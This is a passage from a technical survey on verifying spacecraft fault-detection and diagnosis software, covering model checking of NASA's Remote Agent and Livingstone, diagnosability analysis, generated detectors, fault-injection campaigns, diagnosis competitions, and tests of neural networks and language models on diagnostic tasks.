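| B | Stuck | No bad readings | C after a reading, B after a reset |
| C | Stuck | One bad reading | D after a reading, B after a reset |
| D | Stuck | Alarm | D |

The checker starts at A, follows every step to B, C and D, and stops when it finds no new states. Engineers write the properties in temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("always") and F ("at some later time") to ordinary logic. For example, G ¬(healthy ∧ alarm) means that the monitor never gives a false alarm. This property holds because the search never reaches a state with a healthy valve and an alarm.

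The property that a stuck valve always leads to an alarm is written G (stuck → F alarm), and it does not hold. The counterexample is the endless sequence A, B, C, B, C, ..., in which an operator sends a reset after every bad reading. A tester who jams the valve and waits two seconds would see the alarm work and miss this sequence. If the designer makes the monitor ignore resets before an alarm, a stuck valve can only go from B to C to D, and the property holds.

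The proof about false alarms is limited because the model omits electrical noise, so a healthy valve never gives a bad reading. If the engineer adds noise, two noisy readings in a row produce a false alarm, and the checker finds it immediately.

Real systems have far more states. Each extra component that can be on or off doubles the number of combinations, so 30 of them allow more than a billion. Engineers keep the search manageable by leaving detail out of the model, or by using a checker that handles large sets of states at once.

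### Five errors in the Remote Agent

The Remote Agent was an experimental program for controlling a spacecraft with little help from the ground. It had a planner, an executive that issued commands, and a diagnosis program called Livingstone. In April and May 1997, two years before the Remote Agent flew, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues examined part of the executive with SPIN, a model checker for programs in which several tasks run at the same time (*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*).

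When a task in the executive needs the camera to be on, it first locks that condition in a table so that no other task can switch the camera off. A background program, the daemon, acts as a kind of fault monitor. It compares the table with a database of the spacecraft's actual condition and, if a locked condition no longer holds, interrupts the tasks that depend on it. The daemon stays idle until the table or the database changes.

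The team reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to a 500-line model with only a few tasks. This took about 12 person-weeks, and the checking took about one week. Each search took at most 20 seconds. They checked that a task always releases its locks before it ends, and that when a locked condition breaks, every task relying on it stops.

Model checking revealed five errors in the executive. One violated the first property, three violated the second, and one ran some code twice, which only wasted time. *Formal Verification for a Next-Generation Space Shuttle* reports that the executive's developers considered four of the errors important and did not think ordinary testing would have found them.

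One of the errors was in the daemon, and it needed an unlucky sequence of events:

1. The daemon checks the table and finds nothing wrong.
2. It looks at a counter of events, sees that nothing new has happened, and decides to sleep.
3. Before it falls asleep, a locked condition breaks. The counter goes up and a wake-up signal goes out.
4. The signal has no effect on a daemon that is still awake. The daemon then goes to sleep, and the broken condition stays undetected.

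This is a race condition, an error that appears only when two tasks run in a particular order. Havelund and colleagues suggested putting steps 2 and 4 inside a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt.

Because the team simplified the program informally, the model could have left out other errors. But the five errors were all in the real code, so none came from the simplification.

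### The deadlock aboard Deep Space 1

The Remote Agent took control of the Deep Space 1 probe on the morning of Monday 17 May 1999. At about 7 a.m. California time on Tuesday, it failed to shut down the ion engine as planned. According to a statement from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), the component that issued commands had stopped, but other parts of the software were still running and the spacecraft was healthy.

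Two tasks were deadlocked, meaning each was waiting for the other. The first had checked its event counter, which showed no new events, so it went on to wait, as the daemon did in the 1997 model. The second task's signal arrived between the check and the wait, so the first task missed it. The second task then waited for a reply that the first would send only after receiving a signal.

The ground team left the software running while they collected diagnostic data, then stopped the experiment by command at 4:10 p.m. They found the error the same afternoon. They wrote a correction, but the mission decided not to send it because the team had not tested it enough and the deadlock was very unlikely to happen again. On Friday they ran a new six-hour scenario with the uncorrected software, which completed the remaining 30% of the experiment's objectives. The risk was probably acceptable because either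 the ground or the spacecraft's fault protection could disable the Remote Agent with a single command.

The error had never appeared in about 3,000 runs on Earth, according to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999). If an error has a one in 10,000 chance of appearing in each run, even 3,000 independent runs will miss it about 74% of the time. Runs on the same test computers are also not fully independent, because the order of tasks depends on the computer and on whatever else it is running.

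Havelund and colleagues then tested whether their tools could have caught the error. On the Friday of the second run, the Remote Agent team gave them the executive's source code without telling them where the error was. They knew only that the error involved communication between the planner and the executive. Some of the group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The others received those lines without being told what looked wrong, and wrote a small model of them in Java. They used a tool called Java PathFinder to translate the model for SPIN, which found the deadlock on Sunday.

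They called this a "clean room" experiment, but people in both halves of the group recognised the pattern from 1997, which helped them decide where to look. The weekend is therefore good evidence that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspicion about a small piece of code, but weaker evidence that the group would have found the error in the whole executive without the earlier case.

Nobody had checked the faulty code before the flight because the 1997 work was meant to test the method, not to validate the Remote Agent, and the programmers wrote that code after the work ended. The 1997 analysis had identified the mistake and how to fix it, but someone later repeated the mistake elsewhere.

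### Checking Livingstone's models

A diagnosis program can run without hanging and still identify the wrong component as faulty. Nelson and Pecheur list four conditions for a program like Livingstone to diagnose faults correctly. The model must describe the hardware correctly, the search engine must work, the sensors must provide enough information, and the program must fit with the rest of the system. Model checking can help most with the model and the sensors.

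Pecheur and Simmons's *From Livingstone to SMV* describes a translator that converts Livingstone's models into the language of SMV, another model checker. Their example is a valve with two normal modes, open and closed, and two failed modes, stuck open and stuck closed. In the closed mode the flow must be off, and a command to open normally moves the valve to the open mode. The valve can jump to a failed mode at any time.

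Like a set of rules, such models can contain conflicts, where the conditions for two transitions hold at once, and gaps, where no transition's conditions hold. The translator can generate checks for both mistakes automatically. It also converts counterexamples back into the names used in the Livingstone model, so the engineer doesn't have to read SMV code. But a counterexample is only a list of states, so the engineer still has to work out which part of the model is wrong.

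With this tool, Pecheur and Simmons found several minor errors in the Deep Space 1 models, which had already gone through extensive conventional testing. They also report that SMV could check a model of a plant for making rocket propellant on Mars, with about 10⁵⁰ states, in less than a minute. SMV describes whole sets of states with logical formulas instead of visiting states one by one, so a formula such as "valve 1 is closed" can stand for an enormous number of them. The propellant plant also suited the method because the system could reach any of its states within three steps.

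These checks never run Livingstone itself, but a companion tool, Livingstone PathFinder, does. Pecheur's *Verification of Intelligent Control Software* explains that the tool takes a script of possible commands and faults, runs the real diagnosis engine through every combination the script allows, and reports any diagnosis that differs from the simulated fault. By default, however, the simulated hardware uses the same Livingstone model as the diagnosis engine. If the model has the wrong flow for a half-open valve, the simulator will produce that flow and the engine will predict it, so the test will pass despite the error.

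### Whether the sensors provide enough information

Even a perfect diagnosis program cannot tell apart two faults that produce the same readings. A fault is diagnosable if the available measurements distinguish it from every other condition within a stated time. Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components*, trace the formal definition to work by Sampath and colleagues in 1995.

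Call one possible history of the machine a run, and write obs(*r*, *n*) for all the commands and readings in run *r* up to step *n*. For a machine that gives readings at every step, a fault *f* is diagnosable with delay *d* if the following holds for every run *r* in which *f* occurs at some step *i*, and for every other run *s*:

if obs(*r*, *i* + *d*) = obs(*s*, *i* + *d*), then *f* has also occurred in *s* by step *i* + *d*.

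A faulty run and a fault-free run may therefore look the same for a while after the fault, but they must look different by the end of the allowed delay.

Two runs that break this rule form a critical pair. Cimatti, Pecheur and Cavada (2003), in *Formal Verification of Diagnosability via Symbolic Model Checking*, search for such pairs by making two copies of the model, giving both the same commands and forcing their readings to be equal. The model checker then looks for a state in which one copy has the fault and the other doesn't. Their version allows no delay, so it checks whether the readings are enough to determine at that moment if the fault is present.

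For example, a controller may command a valve to open, but the flow sensor downstream shows no flow. Either the valve is stuck closed or the sensor has failed and reads zero. The last column of this table shows what happens if the designer adds a switch that senses the valve's position.

| Condition | Flow sensor | Position switch |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | Flow | Open |
| Valve stuck closed | No flow | Closed |
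| Flow sensor dead | No flow | Open |

With only the flow sensor, the two faults always give the same reading, so the monitor can detect that something has failed but can never isolate the fault. With the position switch added, each of the three conditions gives a different pair of readings, and the search finds no critical pair.

This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the controller has commanded the valve to open, since a valve stuck closed looks normal when it is supposed to be closed. The second is that only one part fails at a time. If the valve sticks closed and the switch also fails and shows "open", the readings match those of a dead flow sensor. Cimatti and colleagues call such assumptions the context, and engineers often have to refine it after seeing the first counterexamples.

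Cavada and Pecheur (2003), in *Practical Formal Verification of Diagnosability of Large Models via Symbolic Model Checking*, found the same limit in a model of the propulsion system of the X-34, an experimental NASA launch vehicle. The readings could always distinguish a certain valve that was stuck open from a healthy closed one if at most one part had failed, but not if the valve's position switch had failed too. In the model, the probability of the stuck valve is about one in 10,000, and that of both failures together is about one in 10 million, which Cavada and Pecheur call very unlikely. But the second figure assumes that the failures are independent, and a common cause would make the combination much more likely.

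The checker also found that Livingstone might not detect a stuck-open valve that vents excess pressure from the liquid oxygen tank, a fault that could let all the oxygen escape. Cavada and Pecheur spent a couple of hours going through the counterexample with one of the engineers who had built the model. It involved an unpressurised tank, with pressure changing at rates the real system could not suddenly reach. The model's developers had tested it repeatedly, but it lacked a constraint to rule this out. Once the researchers assumed that the tank was under pressure, the fault became diagnosable.

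The search had therefore found a gap in the model but no fault in the vehicle's design. It was also fast with a newer method, which turned each question into a single large logical formula and solved every case in less than two seconds. The X-34 model had about 800 variables, and checkers that used SMV's original method gave no answer for the doubled model after 24 hours.

### Generating a fault detector

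If a model contains enough information to show that a fault is diagnosable, a computer can also use the model to build a detector for that fault. The European Space Agency funded two projects, AUTOGEF and FAME, to try this, and Bozzano and colleagues set out the theory behind them.

The engineer specifies each alarm by naming a condition and choosing whether the alarm must follow exactly *d* steps later, within *d* steps, or eventually. The detector must be correct, meaning it never raises the alarm unless the condition has occurred, and complete, meaning it never misses the condition.

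It is often impossible for a detector to be complete, which would mean raising an alarm every time the condition occurs. For example, nobody can tell that a light bulb has burnt out until they try to switch it on, so no detector can catch every burnt-out bulb. Bozzano and colleagues therefore let the engineer require an alarm only in runs where the readings are enough to establish the condition. They also require the detector to raise the alarm as soon as the readings make the condition certain.

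To build the detector, the program works out in advance which states the machine could be in after each possible sequence of observations. For the valve in the table, a command to open followed by a reading of no flow leaves two possibilities, a stuck valve or a dead sensor. Something has failed in either case, so the detector can raise a general alarm, but it must keep the stuck-valve alarm off. If the position switch then reads "closed", only the stuck valve remains possible, and the detector raises that alarm too. The detector consists of these sets of possible states and the steps between them.

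Thales Alenia Space tried AUTOGEF on a case study based on the Trace Gas Orbiter, a European Mars probe. The model had 11 components, 10 faults and 90 bits of variables, allowing up to about 10²⁷ combinations. The resulting detector had 754 states, and a model checker confirmed that it met its specification. FAME extended the case study to include the time faults take to spread. FAME covered three kinds of fault in each of two redundant inertial units, which help the spacecraft track its orientation, and produced a detector with 2,413 states.

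The proofs guarantee less than an operator might assume. Both projects specified that alarms come eventually, with no deadline, so the proofs cannot show that an alarm comes within the time to criticality, before the damage becomes irreversible. In the AUTOGEF study, most of the faults were also not diagnosable in every run. When the readings never ruled out a healthy system, the detector could leave some of those faults unreported and still satisfy its specification.

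A detector with hundreds of states is also hard for a person to review. Bozzano and colleagues acknowledge that an automatically generated detector can be complex and hard to understand. They see value in using the same specification to check an existing detector that its designers know well.

### Monitors generated from requirements

Engineers can also use a formal requirement as a run-time monitor, which checks only the run that is actually happening. This takes much less computation than model checking, which examines every possible run before launch, but the monitor reports a violation only after it has occurred.

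Verification often begins with getting people to state what the system should do. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) includes a case study of a robotic system whose developers had not formalised detailed requirements. The researchers wrote them using FRET, a tool that turns structured English into logic, and generated monitors that identified violations while the system was running.

The program that generates the monitor can contain errors. NASA uses a language called Copilot to write monitors for experimental vehicles such as drones and rovers, and Copilot converts them automatically into C code. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, built a tool that compares each monitor with its C code step by step and proves that both trigger the same responses with the same values on any input.

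Developing the tool exposed several bugs in Copilot, including memory errors and incorrect C code. One bug affected a function that returns the sign of a number. For zero, Copilot's definition gave 0 but the C code gave 1. A monitor that used the function to check whether a vehicle had stopped could have given the wrong answer when it had. Copilot's developers have since fixed these bugs.

Scott and colleagues specify that this is verification, not validation. Their example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperature readings, turns the heating on below 18°C and turns it off above 21°C. If the temperature probe sticks at 20°C, the C code will do nothing, however cold the room gets. The proof remains valid because the original monitor would also do nothing.

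Translating a requirement into logic can also change it. In *Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller*, Bozzano, Fall and colleagues (2026) formalised the requirements of a simulated airliner autopilot, one of which limits how long the aircraft may take to settle at a new speed. The original requirement defined the tolerance relative to the speed at which the aircraft finally settles, which is unknown until the manoeuvre ends, so a monitor could not use it in flight. The researchers based the tolerance on the size of the commanded change instead. For a change from 230 to 235 metres per second, the speed must come within 0.25 metres per second of the target in 20 seconds and stay there.

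They also gave the autopilot a voter and three copies of each sensor, and added sensor faults. A model checker picks the fault scenarios, a simulator runs them, and the tool checks the recorded runs against the requirements. The formal guarantee is that the chosen scenarios cover the cases the engineer asked for, not every possible flight.

The voter averages the readings of two sensors when they agree and the third does not. One simulated fault makes a sensor's reading shrink steadily towards zero. If two sensors' readings shrink at the same rate, they agree with each other, and the voter discards the healthy sensor's reading. A scenario with only one faulty sensor would never reveal this error.

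### A fault outside the model

Cimatti and colleagues explicitly did not address whether the model matches the real machine, and the proof cannot show whether it does. Nelson and Pecheur recommended model checking for NASA's next generation of launch vehicles but insisted that testing was still essential.

A proof can even make a wrong diagnosis look more certain. Suppose that debris blocks the pipe between the valve and the flow sensor in the earlier example. The valve is open, the position switch shows that it is open, and the flow sensor correctly reports no flow. The only explanation for those readings in the table is a dead flow sensor. A detector generated from that model would therefore report a dead sensor as a certainty, and an operator who believed it might ignore the flow sensor's correct reading. The checker would find the ambiguity at once if the model included a blocked pipe,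 but an engineer would have to think of adding one.

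## Injecting faults in simulators and test rigs

Fault injection means causing or simulating a fault on purpose to see how the monitor responds. For example, an engineer with access to the real pipe could block it and check the detector's output. Faults can be injected in a simulator, on a test rig or even in flight. Fault injection can exercise the actual monitor, along with the code that reads the sensors and applies the limits, so it can reveal errors that a proof about a model leaves out. But it tests the monitor only on the faults that engineers inject, in the conditions they choose.

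### Designing a campaign

Engineers normally take the faults to inject from a failure analysis, which lists how each component can fail and what would follow. For example, a relay can stick open or closed, and a sensor can freeze at one value or read too high by a constant amount.

Engineers then decide how to produce each fault. *First International Diagnosis Competition* (Kurtoglu, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2009) describes three ways of doing this on an electrical power rig at NASA's Ames Research Center. Engineers can interfere with the hardware, for instance by tripping a circuit breaker by hand. They can use software to block a command, send an unwanted one or alter the sensor data. They can also install a part that is already broken, such as a blown light bulb. Altering the data is inexpensive and repeatable, but the engineer has to alter every reading that the real fault would disturb.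 If the data show an open relay with current still flowing through it, the test simulates a failed position sensor, not an open relay.

How a fault develops also matters. For a later contest on the same rig, the PHM Society (2010), an association of machine-health specialists, added drifting and intermittent faults to the abrupt ones. A counter that needs three bad readings in a row never raises an alarm if a fault spoils two readings out of every three, because each good reading resets the count to zero. Small faults can also be hard to detect. *The DX Competition 2025 and Its Benchmarks* (Pill, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes an engine test bench where the injected sensor faults scale a reading up or down by 5 to 15%, so a 10% error in the air-flow reading is tiny when little air is flowing.

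Engineers need to inject the same fault in several operating modes, because some faults show up in only one. They also add noise to the readings. Some runs need to contain no fault, to test for false alarms, because a monitor that always raised the alarm would detect every injected fault.

Whoever injects a fault knows what it is, so a diagnosis can be scored against it. *Empirical Evaluation of Diagnostic Algorithm Performance Using a Generic Framework* (Feldman, Kurtoglu and colleagues, 2010) describes test software that feeds sensor readings to a diagnosis program on a fixed schedule, and sends the details of the injected fault only to the program that records the results. Evaluators have to decide whether to compare the diagnosis with the injected fault or with what the readings could establish. If the readings fit five faults equally well, the best possible diagnoser will list all five,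 and marking four of them wrong would penalise it for a shortage of sensors.

The number of combinations is another problem. Faults can occur in pairs, each fault can vary in size and timing, and each limit in the monitor can vary too. Schumann, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues, in *A Tool Chain for the V&V of NASA Cryogenic Fuel Loading* (V&V is verification and validation), divide the range of each such parameter into five levels, from much lower than normal to much higher. Ten parameters then allow 5¹⁰ combinations, or about 9.8 million. Their tool instead picks tests so that every pair of levels from different parameters occurs together at least once. This takes 45 tests for ten parameters, or 309 to cover every triple.

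The saving depends on the assumption that no error needs more than two or three conditions to coincide. The tests could miss an error that needs four. Schumann and colleagues think the assumption usually holds, and they cite an earlier case in which covering every combination of three conditions cut the number of tests more than a thousandfold and lost only about 2% of the code coverage.

### NASA's fuel-loading diagnoser

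Schumann and colleagues built their tools for a plant at NASA's Kennedy Space Center that pumps liquid oxygen into rockets. The plant's diagnosis system uses a commercial program called TEAMS and includes several hundred tests and almost 2,000 ways components can fail. A test is a check such as "pressure too low", and TEAMS uses a table showing which faults would make which tests fail. When a test passes, TEAMS rules out the faults that would have made it fail, and when a test fails, it treats those faults as possible causes. This method is fast and takes a predictable time, but the table can't represent how quickly an effect spreads or how likely each fault is.

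The tool chain therefore translates the TEAMS model into a timed failure propagation graph, which adds the order and delay with which effects appear, and a Bayesian network, which adds the probability of each fault. Engineers then run the same scenarios through all of the programs. If one of the new models narrows the cause to one valve where TEAMS leaves three possible, the engineers know what kind of information TEAMS lacks.

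The scenario generator takes a list of faults and a sequence of operating modes and computes which alarms should follow and when. To imitate real data, it can delete some alarms, add false ones, and make others flicker on and off. A separate physics simulator produces realistic pressures and flows, so engineers can compare the alarms the model predicts with those the limits would trigger.

The case study covered a small part of a plant of this kind, with two pressure sensors, a flow sensor and three drain valves that could each stick partly open. If the valve nearest the pump stuck, the pressure there dropped almost at once and the measured flow fell. If either of the others stuck, the flow rose, because extra oxygen passed the sensor on its way to the drain. The time the pressures took to settle also differed for each valve, so timing could distinguish faults that looked the same in a table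 of passes and failures.

Schumann and colleagues compared an emulator of the TEAMS method with two versions of the graph. "Found" is the share of injected faults that the program reported, and "correct" is the share of reported faults that were real.

| Program | Found, ideal alarms | Correct, ideal alarms | Found, realistic alarms | Correct, realistic alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEAMS emulator | 100% | 66% | 90% | 47% |
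| Graph from the same model | 100% | 66% | 100% | 59% |
| Graph with timing and an extra link | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |

With realistic alarms, more than half of the faults the TEAMS emulator reported did not exist. It also missed some real faults, possibly because it starts afresh at every time step and so reports nothing when a flickering alarm is off. The graph program waits for the alarms to settle.

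With ideal alarms, the emulator and the basic graph gave the same diagnoses, and a third of the faults they reported were wrong. Their agreement is unsurprising because the tools had generated the graph from the TEAMS model. When two diagnosers share a model, their agreement is weak evidence that they are correct. The improvement came from information the researchers took from the physics simulator.

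These percentages apply to a three-valve example and an emulator, so they can't be used to predict how well the plant's own system would perform. They show that the tools can be used to find a weakness and a possible fix. The researchers also varied the alarm limits and found that one limit caught a fault only when the fault was large. For another sensor, no limit worked, because the reading returned to normal while the fault was still present, and a limit tight enough to catch the brief disturbance also tripped in normal operation.

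### The 2009 competition

A developer who tests a diagnoser on faults they chose can unintentionally make it look good. In 2009, NASA Ames and the Palo Alto Research Center ran a competition that tested twelve programs on the same faults. Entrants received a description of each system and some sample data, and the organisers then ran the programs on new scenarios.

The main system was the electrical power rig at Ames, which has batteries, relays, circuit breakers, and loads such as fans and pumps, much like a spacecraft's power system. Nine programs competed on a small version with 37 components and 62 scenarios, of which 30 had no faults and 32 had one. Six competed on the full version, which had 173 components and 120 scenarios, including 30 with two faults and 10 with three. On the full version, the organisers also switched equipment on and off during the runs, so readings could change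 even when nothing had broken.

A false alarm was any alarm in a healthy run or before the fault began. A classification error was a component whose reported condition differed from its real one. These are the results for the small version:

| Program | Method | False alarms | Missed faults | Classification errors | Mean detection time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProADAPT | Probabilistic | 3% | 3% | 2 | 1.39 s | 72.80 |
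| RODON | Model-based | 6% | 10% | 10 | 0.22 s | 59.85 |
| HyDE-S | Model-based | 20% | 7% | 26 | 0.13 s | 59.50 |
| RacerX | Change detection | 6% | 16% | 32 | 0.13 s | 51.85 |
| RulesRule | Rule-based | 82% | 0% | 76 | 1.00 s | 51.80 |
| FACT | Model-based | 28% | 7% | 25 | 0.37 s | 50.40 |
| Wizards of Oz | Model-based | 0% | 50% | 24 | 11.53 s | 46.30 |
| Fault Buster | Statistical | 13% | 34% | 32 | 1.89 s | 35.75 |
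| HyDE-A | Model-based | 0% | 47% | 26.6 | 13.22 s | 31.75 |

A program that reported every component as healthy in every run would have made 32 classification errors, one for each injected fault. Only ProADAPT and RODON did much better. Naming the wrong component as faulty counted as two errors, one for the healthy part and one for the faulty part, while reporting no fault counted as one. Some programs also lost credit for misspelling component names.

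RulesRule missed no faults because it raised the alarm almost all the time. Its developers had derived its rules from the sample data, and the rules contained an error. It still came fifth overall, partly because it ranked first on missed faults and on the time taken to isolate faults.

### Why the rankings depended on the metric

The organisers ranked the programs on eight measures, gave 10 points for first place, 8 for second, 7 for third and so on, and multiplied the points by a weight for each measure. The competition had not specified a use for the programs, so the organisers imagined several and averaged the weights that suited each. For example, a system that decides whether to abort a mission has to detect faults quickly, while a maintenance crew mainly wants to know which part to replace.

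No program ranked in the top two on every measure. On detection time alone, RacerX would have won and ProADAPT would have come sixth, but RacerX could not identify faulty parts. The ranking was also sensitive to small changes in the weights. RODON beat HyDE-S by 0.35 points, but moving one percent of the total weight from classification errors to isolation time would have put HyDE-S ahead, 59.80 to 59.65. Kurtoglu and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would affect the results and leave the question for later study.

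The entrants' results depended on their modelling choices as well as their algorithms. HyDE-S and HyDE-A used the same diagnosis engine, but different people built their models. The modeller of HyDE-A had the full rig in mind and made the program wait for readings to settle after any change. On the small version of the rig, where only faults caused changes, HyDE-A took about 100 times as long as HyDE-S to detect a fault, but it gave no false alarms. It also missed nearly half of the faults.

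That caution made more sense on the full rig. In one scenario, a command opened a relay, but the relay's sensor still showed it as closed 51 milliseconds later and changed only at the next update, half a second after that. This delay was normal, and the sample data included examples of it, but a program that required an immediate change would raise a false alarm. RODON's false alarm rate was 54% on the full rig and 6% on the small version. HyDE gave no false alarms but missed 30% of the faults.

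ProADAPT also had the top score on the full rig. *The ProADAPT System in the 2009 Diagnostic Challenge Competition* (Ricks and Mengshoel, 2009) reports an accuracy above 96% and a mean diagnosis time below one second. In the competition's results, however, ProADAPT correctly classified 97% of the small rig's scenarios as faulty or healthy but only 88% of the full rig's. It took about 4 seconds to isolate a fault on the small rig and about 12 seconds on the full rig. The paper's shorter time may count only computation.

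RODON was the official winner of both versions because the teams behind ProADAPT and another high scorer, StanfordDA, had already done funded work on the rig. RODON also won a third event, on digital circuits, despite finishing last of three, because the other two teams included people who had helped design the competition. The organisers had also used one of the programs, Lydia, to create the scenarios, since producing a difficult fault required a program that could work out how difficult it was.

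Diagnoses of the circuits were also hard to score fairly. The circuits had up to 3,512 components and only a few faults, so a program that reported no faults would have come close to winning on classification errors. The organisers therefore estimated how many parts a technician would have to replace before the circuit worked. Finding *n* faulty parts among *m* by trial and error takes about *nm*/(*n* + 1) replacements, or half the parts for a single fault. Scores on this measure fell steeply as the circuits grew, but even a perfect diagnoser would have done little better, because so many different faults produced the same outputs.

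Later contests dealt with some of these problems. In 2010, the PHM Society set three tasks, two for unmanned aircraft missions and one for maintaining digital systems, each with its own metrics. This makes a win easier to interpret, but it doesn't remove the trade-offs. In the 2011 results (NASA, 2011), the programs QED and Antigen tied at 98.7% for detection accuracy. QED detected faults six times as fast, with fewer classification errors and a much lower cost score. Antigen missed half as many faults and isolated faults in half the time.

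### Tests that react to the software

The competition scenarios were recordings, so a program could not affect what happened next. Fault-handling software, by contrast, changes how the system behaves. For example, it might restart a unit after an error and switch to the spare only if the error comes back. To test the switch, a tester has to wait for the restart and then cause the error again. But the specification may not give the exact time of the restart, so a fixed script can easily inject the second error too early.

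Bloem, Fey and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Adaptive Test Strategies from Temporal Logic Specifications*, generate tests that choose each input based on the software's previous outputs. They treat testing as a game against the software, and a program searches for a strategy that wins whatever the software does within its specification.

Their worked example is a traffic light at a farm road, with a camera that should photograph any car that races off as soon as its light turns green. To check that the camera signal isn't dead, the test begins with no car waiting, which must eventually turn the highway's light green. The test then signals that a car has arrived, waits for the farm road's light to turn green, and immediately removes the car. Correct software must then take a picture, however long the earlier steps took.

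Engineers can generate such a test from the specification alone, before anyone has written the software. The method first looks for a strategy that exposes an error even if it occurs only once. If none exists, it looks for one that exposes errors that recur, then errors that persist from some point on, and finally permanent errors. The strategy is guaranteed to expose the error only if the test runs long enough, and Bloem and colleagues leave the user to judge how long that is.

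They applied the method to a safety-critical part of Eu:CROPIS, a satellite from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), using a specification of its fault handling. They measured how much of the code the tests ran and how many small, deliberate programming errors the tests caught. Adding the generated strategies to random tests improved both figures, because the strategies reached behaviour that needs a complex sequence of inputs, which random testing is unlikely to produce. The generated tests check for departures from the specification, so they would not reveal that the specified recovery is wrong.

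### Neural networks and language models

A neural network trained to recognise faults has no rules for a reviewer to read, so developers depend heavily on injected faults to train and test it. Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues (2024) built one to detect frozen readings from an accelerometer and a unit that measures rotation, described in *Convolutional Neural Network Design and Evaluation*. Limit checks miss a reading frozen at a normal value, so the spacecraft may detect the fault only when its consequences appear elsewhere.

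Researchers tested the network for Astrone KI, a drone-like craft for exploring asteroids and other small bodies, in an Airbus simulator. The simulator includes the sensors, the attitude control and a conventional European FDIR module, so they could check both whether the network's output was right and whether it would trigger a recovery. They froze readings at either the last value or a random one, on different axes, with and without noise. Each fault began at a random time and lasted 30 to 110 samples.

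Gallon and colleagues describe the network's performance as outstanding but still consider the technology experimental until its robustness is thoroughly proven. The test design supports that caution, because the same simulator supplied the training and test data, all the simulated flights left from one point over a flat surface, and the two sensors never failed together. The researchers also chose the maximum fault length partly to fit many faults into each simulation. They had good reasons for these choices, but a network can learn patterns specific to a simulator along with the signs of a fault.

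They also argue that the usual accuracy measures, which score each sample separately, are poorly suited to this job. Most samples are healthy, so a network that never reported a fault would still be right most of the time. It is more useful to measure how much the reported fault overlaps with the real one, and whether the alarm lasts long enough to start a recovery.

Another learned detector, cited by Gallon and colleagues, had almost perfect accuracy on most of 21 kinds of fault in a simulator from the LightSail 2 mission. Some researchers use real telemetry instead, and several have reported successive improvements on the same recordings from NASA spacecraft such as the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter. Real recordings avoid the simulator's simplifications, but when teams keep adjusting their methods to beat the last score on the same data, the scores can rise faster than the ability to detect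 new faults.

*Are Diagnostic Concepts Within the Reach of LLMs?* (Sztyber-Betley, Chanthery and colleagues, 2025) tested whether general-purpose language models can do the reasoning that model-based diagnosis requires, using three OpenAI models and 23 arithmetic and logic circuits. One example circuit has three multipliers and two adders. The first adder should give 2 × 3 + 2 × 3 = 12 but gives 10, while the second correctly gives 12.

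The wrong output depends on multipliers 1 and 2 and adder 1, so at least one of them must be faulty. A set of parts that must include a faulty one is called a conflict. The two outputs should also be equal, because both use multiplier 2 and because multipliers 1 and 3 should both give 6. They aren't equal, so multipliers 1 and 3 and the two adders form a second conflict. A diagnosis has to include at least one part from each conflict. The minimal diagnoses are multiplier 1 alone, adder 1 alone, multipliers 2 and 3 together, or multiplier 2 with adder 2.

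The researchers scored each step with F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that were correct with the share of the correct answers it found, and has a maximum of 1. The o3-mini model averaged 0.92 for finding conflicts and 0.78 for turning them into diagnoses. The larger o1 was better at finding conflicts but not at turning them into diagnoses. The cheaper 4o-mini did worst at picking out the sets of equations to test, even though it could write and run code.

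These scores are slightly too high as a measure of the models' ability, because the researchers gave the models correct inputs at every step, so an early mistake could not affect later answers. The models got worse at producing diagnoses as the circuits grew more complex. They also did poorly on the conflict-finding task when there were no conflicts, which could lead to false alarms on healthy equipment in a working monitor.

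Sztyber-Betley and colleagues concluded that language models were not yet an alternative to diagnosis algorithms. The newest of the three models they tested dates from January 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform. They also objected that the answers varied from run to run, and that a model run over a network has no firm limit on its response time, which rules it out for faults that become critical within seconds. These two objections depend less on the model's ability. Conventional software already solves these problems exactly, and the researchers used it to mark the answers. A language model could be more useful for turning engineering diagrams into models for that software, which is slow work by hand.

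### Faults that nobody listed

In 2025, after a long gap, Pill and colleagues revived the diagnosis competition with three new problems, each testing whether a program can cope with something its developers had not seen. One of the problems was the engine test bench, which an earlier contest had also used. Linköping University's *IFAC Safeprocess 2024 Competition LiU-ICE Industrial Fault Diagnosis Benchmark* lists that contest's criteria as false alarms, missed faults, delay, isolation accuracy and computation time. According to Pill and colleagues, the entrants generally did better on the training data than on data that the organisers had held back. For 2025, the organisers again kept the test data secret and warned that it might include different driving patterns.

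The second problem was a simulated steam line in a power plant. Entrants received recordings of healthy operation only, and their programs had to detect 16 kinds of fault as well as cyberattacks. The third problem was a DLR rocket engine called LUMEN. Entrants could simulate 21 known faults, but the organisers also injected others without saying what they were. A good program should report these as unknown instead of classifying them as known faults. *DX'25 proceedings available, DX'25 award winners* (2025) records an award for one competition entry, which combined learning from data with knowledge of the system's structure, and announces another contest.

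Secret faults test whether a diagnoser can cope with surprises, which an ordinary campaign cannot do. But someone still has to think of the faults. If neither the entrants nor the organisers imagine debris in a particular pipe, no scenario will include it, and a perfect score will not show whether the diagnoser can handle it.

The LUMEN organisers also tried to avoid the weakness of Livingstone PathFinder, which by default simulates the hardware with the diagnoser's own model. Entrants developed their programs on one simulator, and the organisers tested them on another that stood in for the real engine and had slightly different physical parameters.

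A program that relies on exact values from the first simulator should do badly on the second. But changing the parameters does not add physical effects that the equations leave out. The simulator that entrants received also differs from measurements on the real engine by up to 10%, while the injected sensor faults change a reading by up to 20%, so the smaller faults are no larger than the simulator's own errors. DLR has fired the real engine successfully in two test campaigns, but it cannot deliberately collect fault data because a fault might destroy the engine.

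## Trials in mission control and in space

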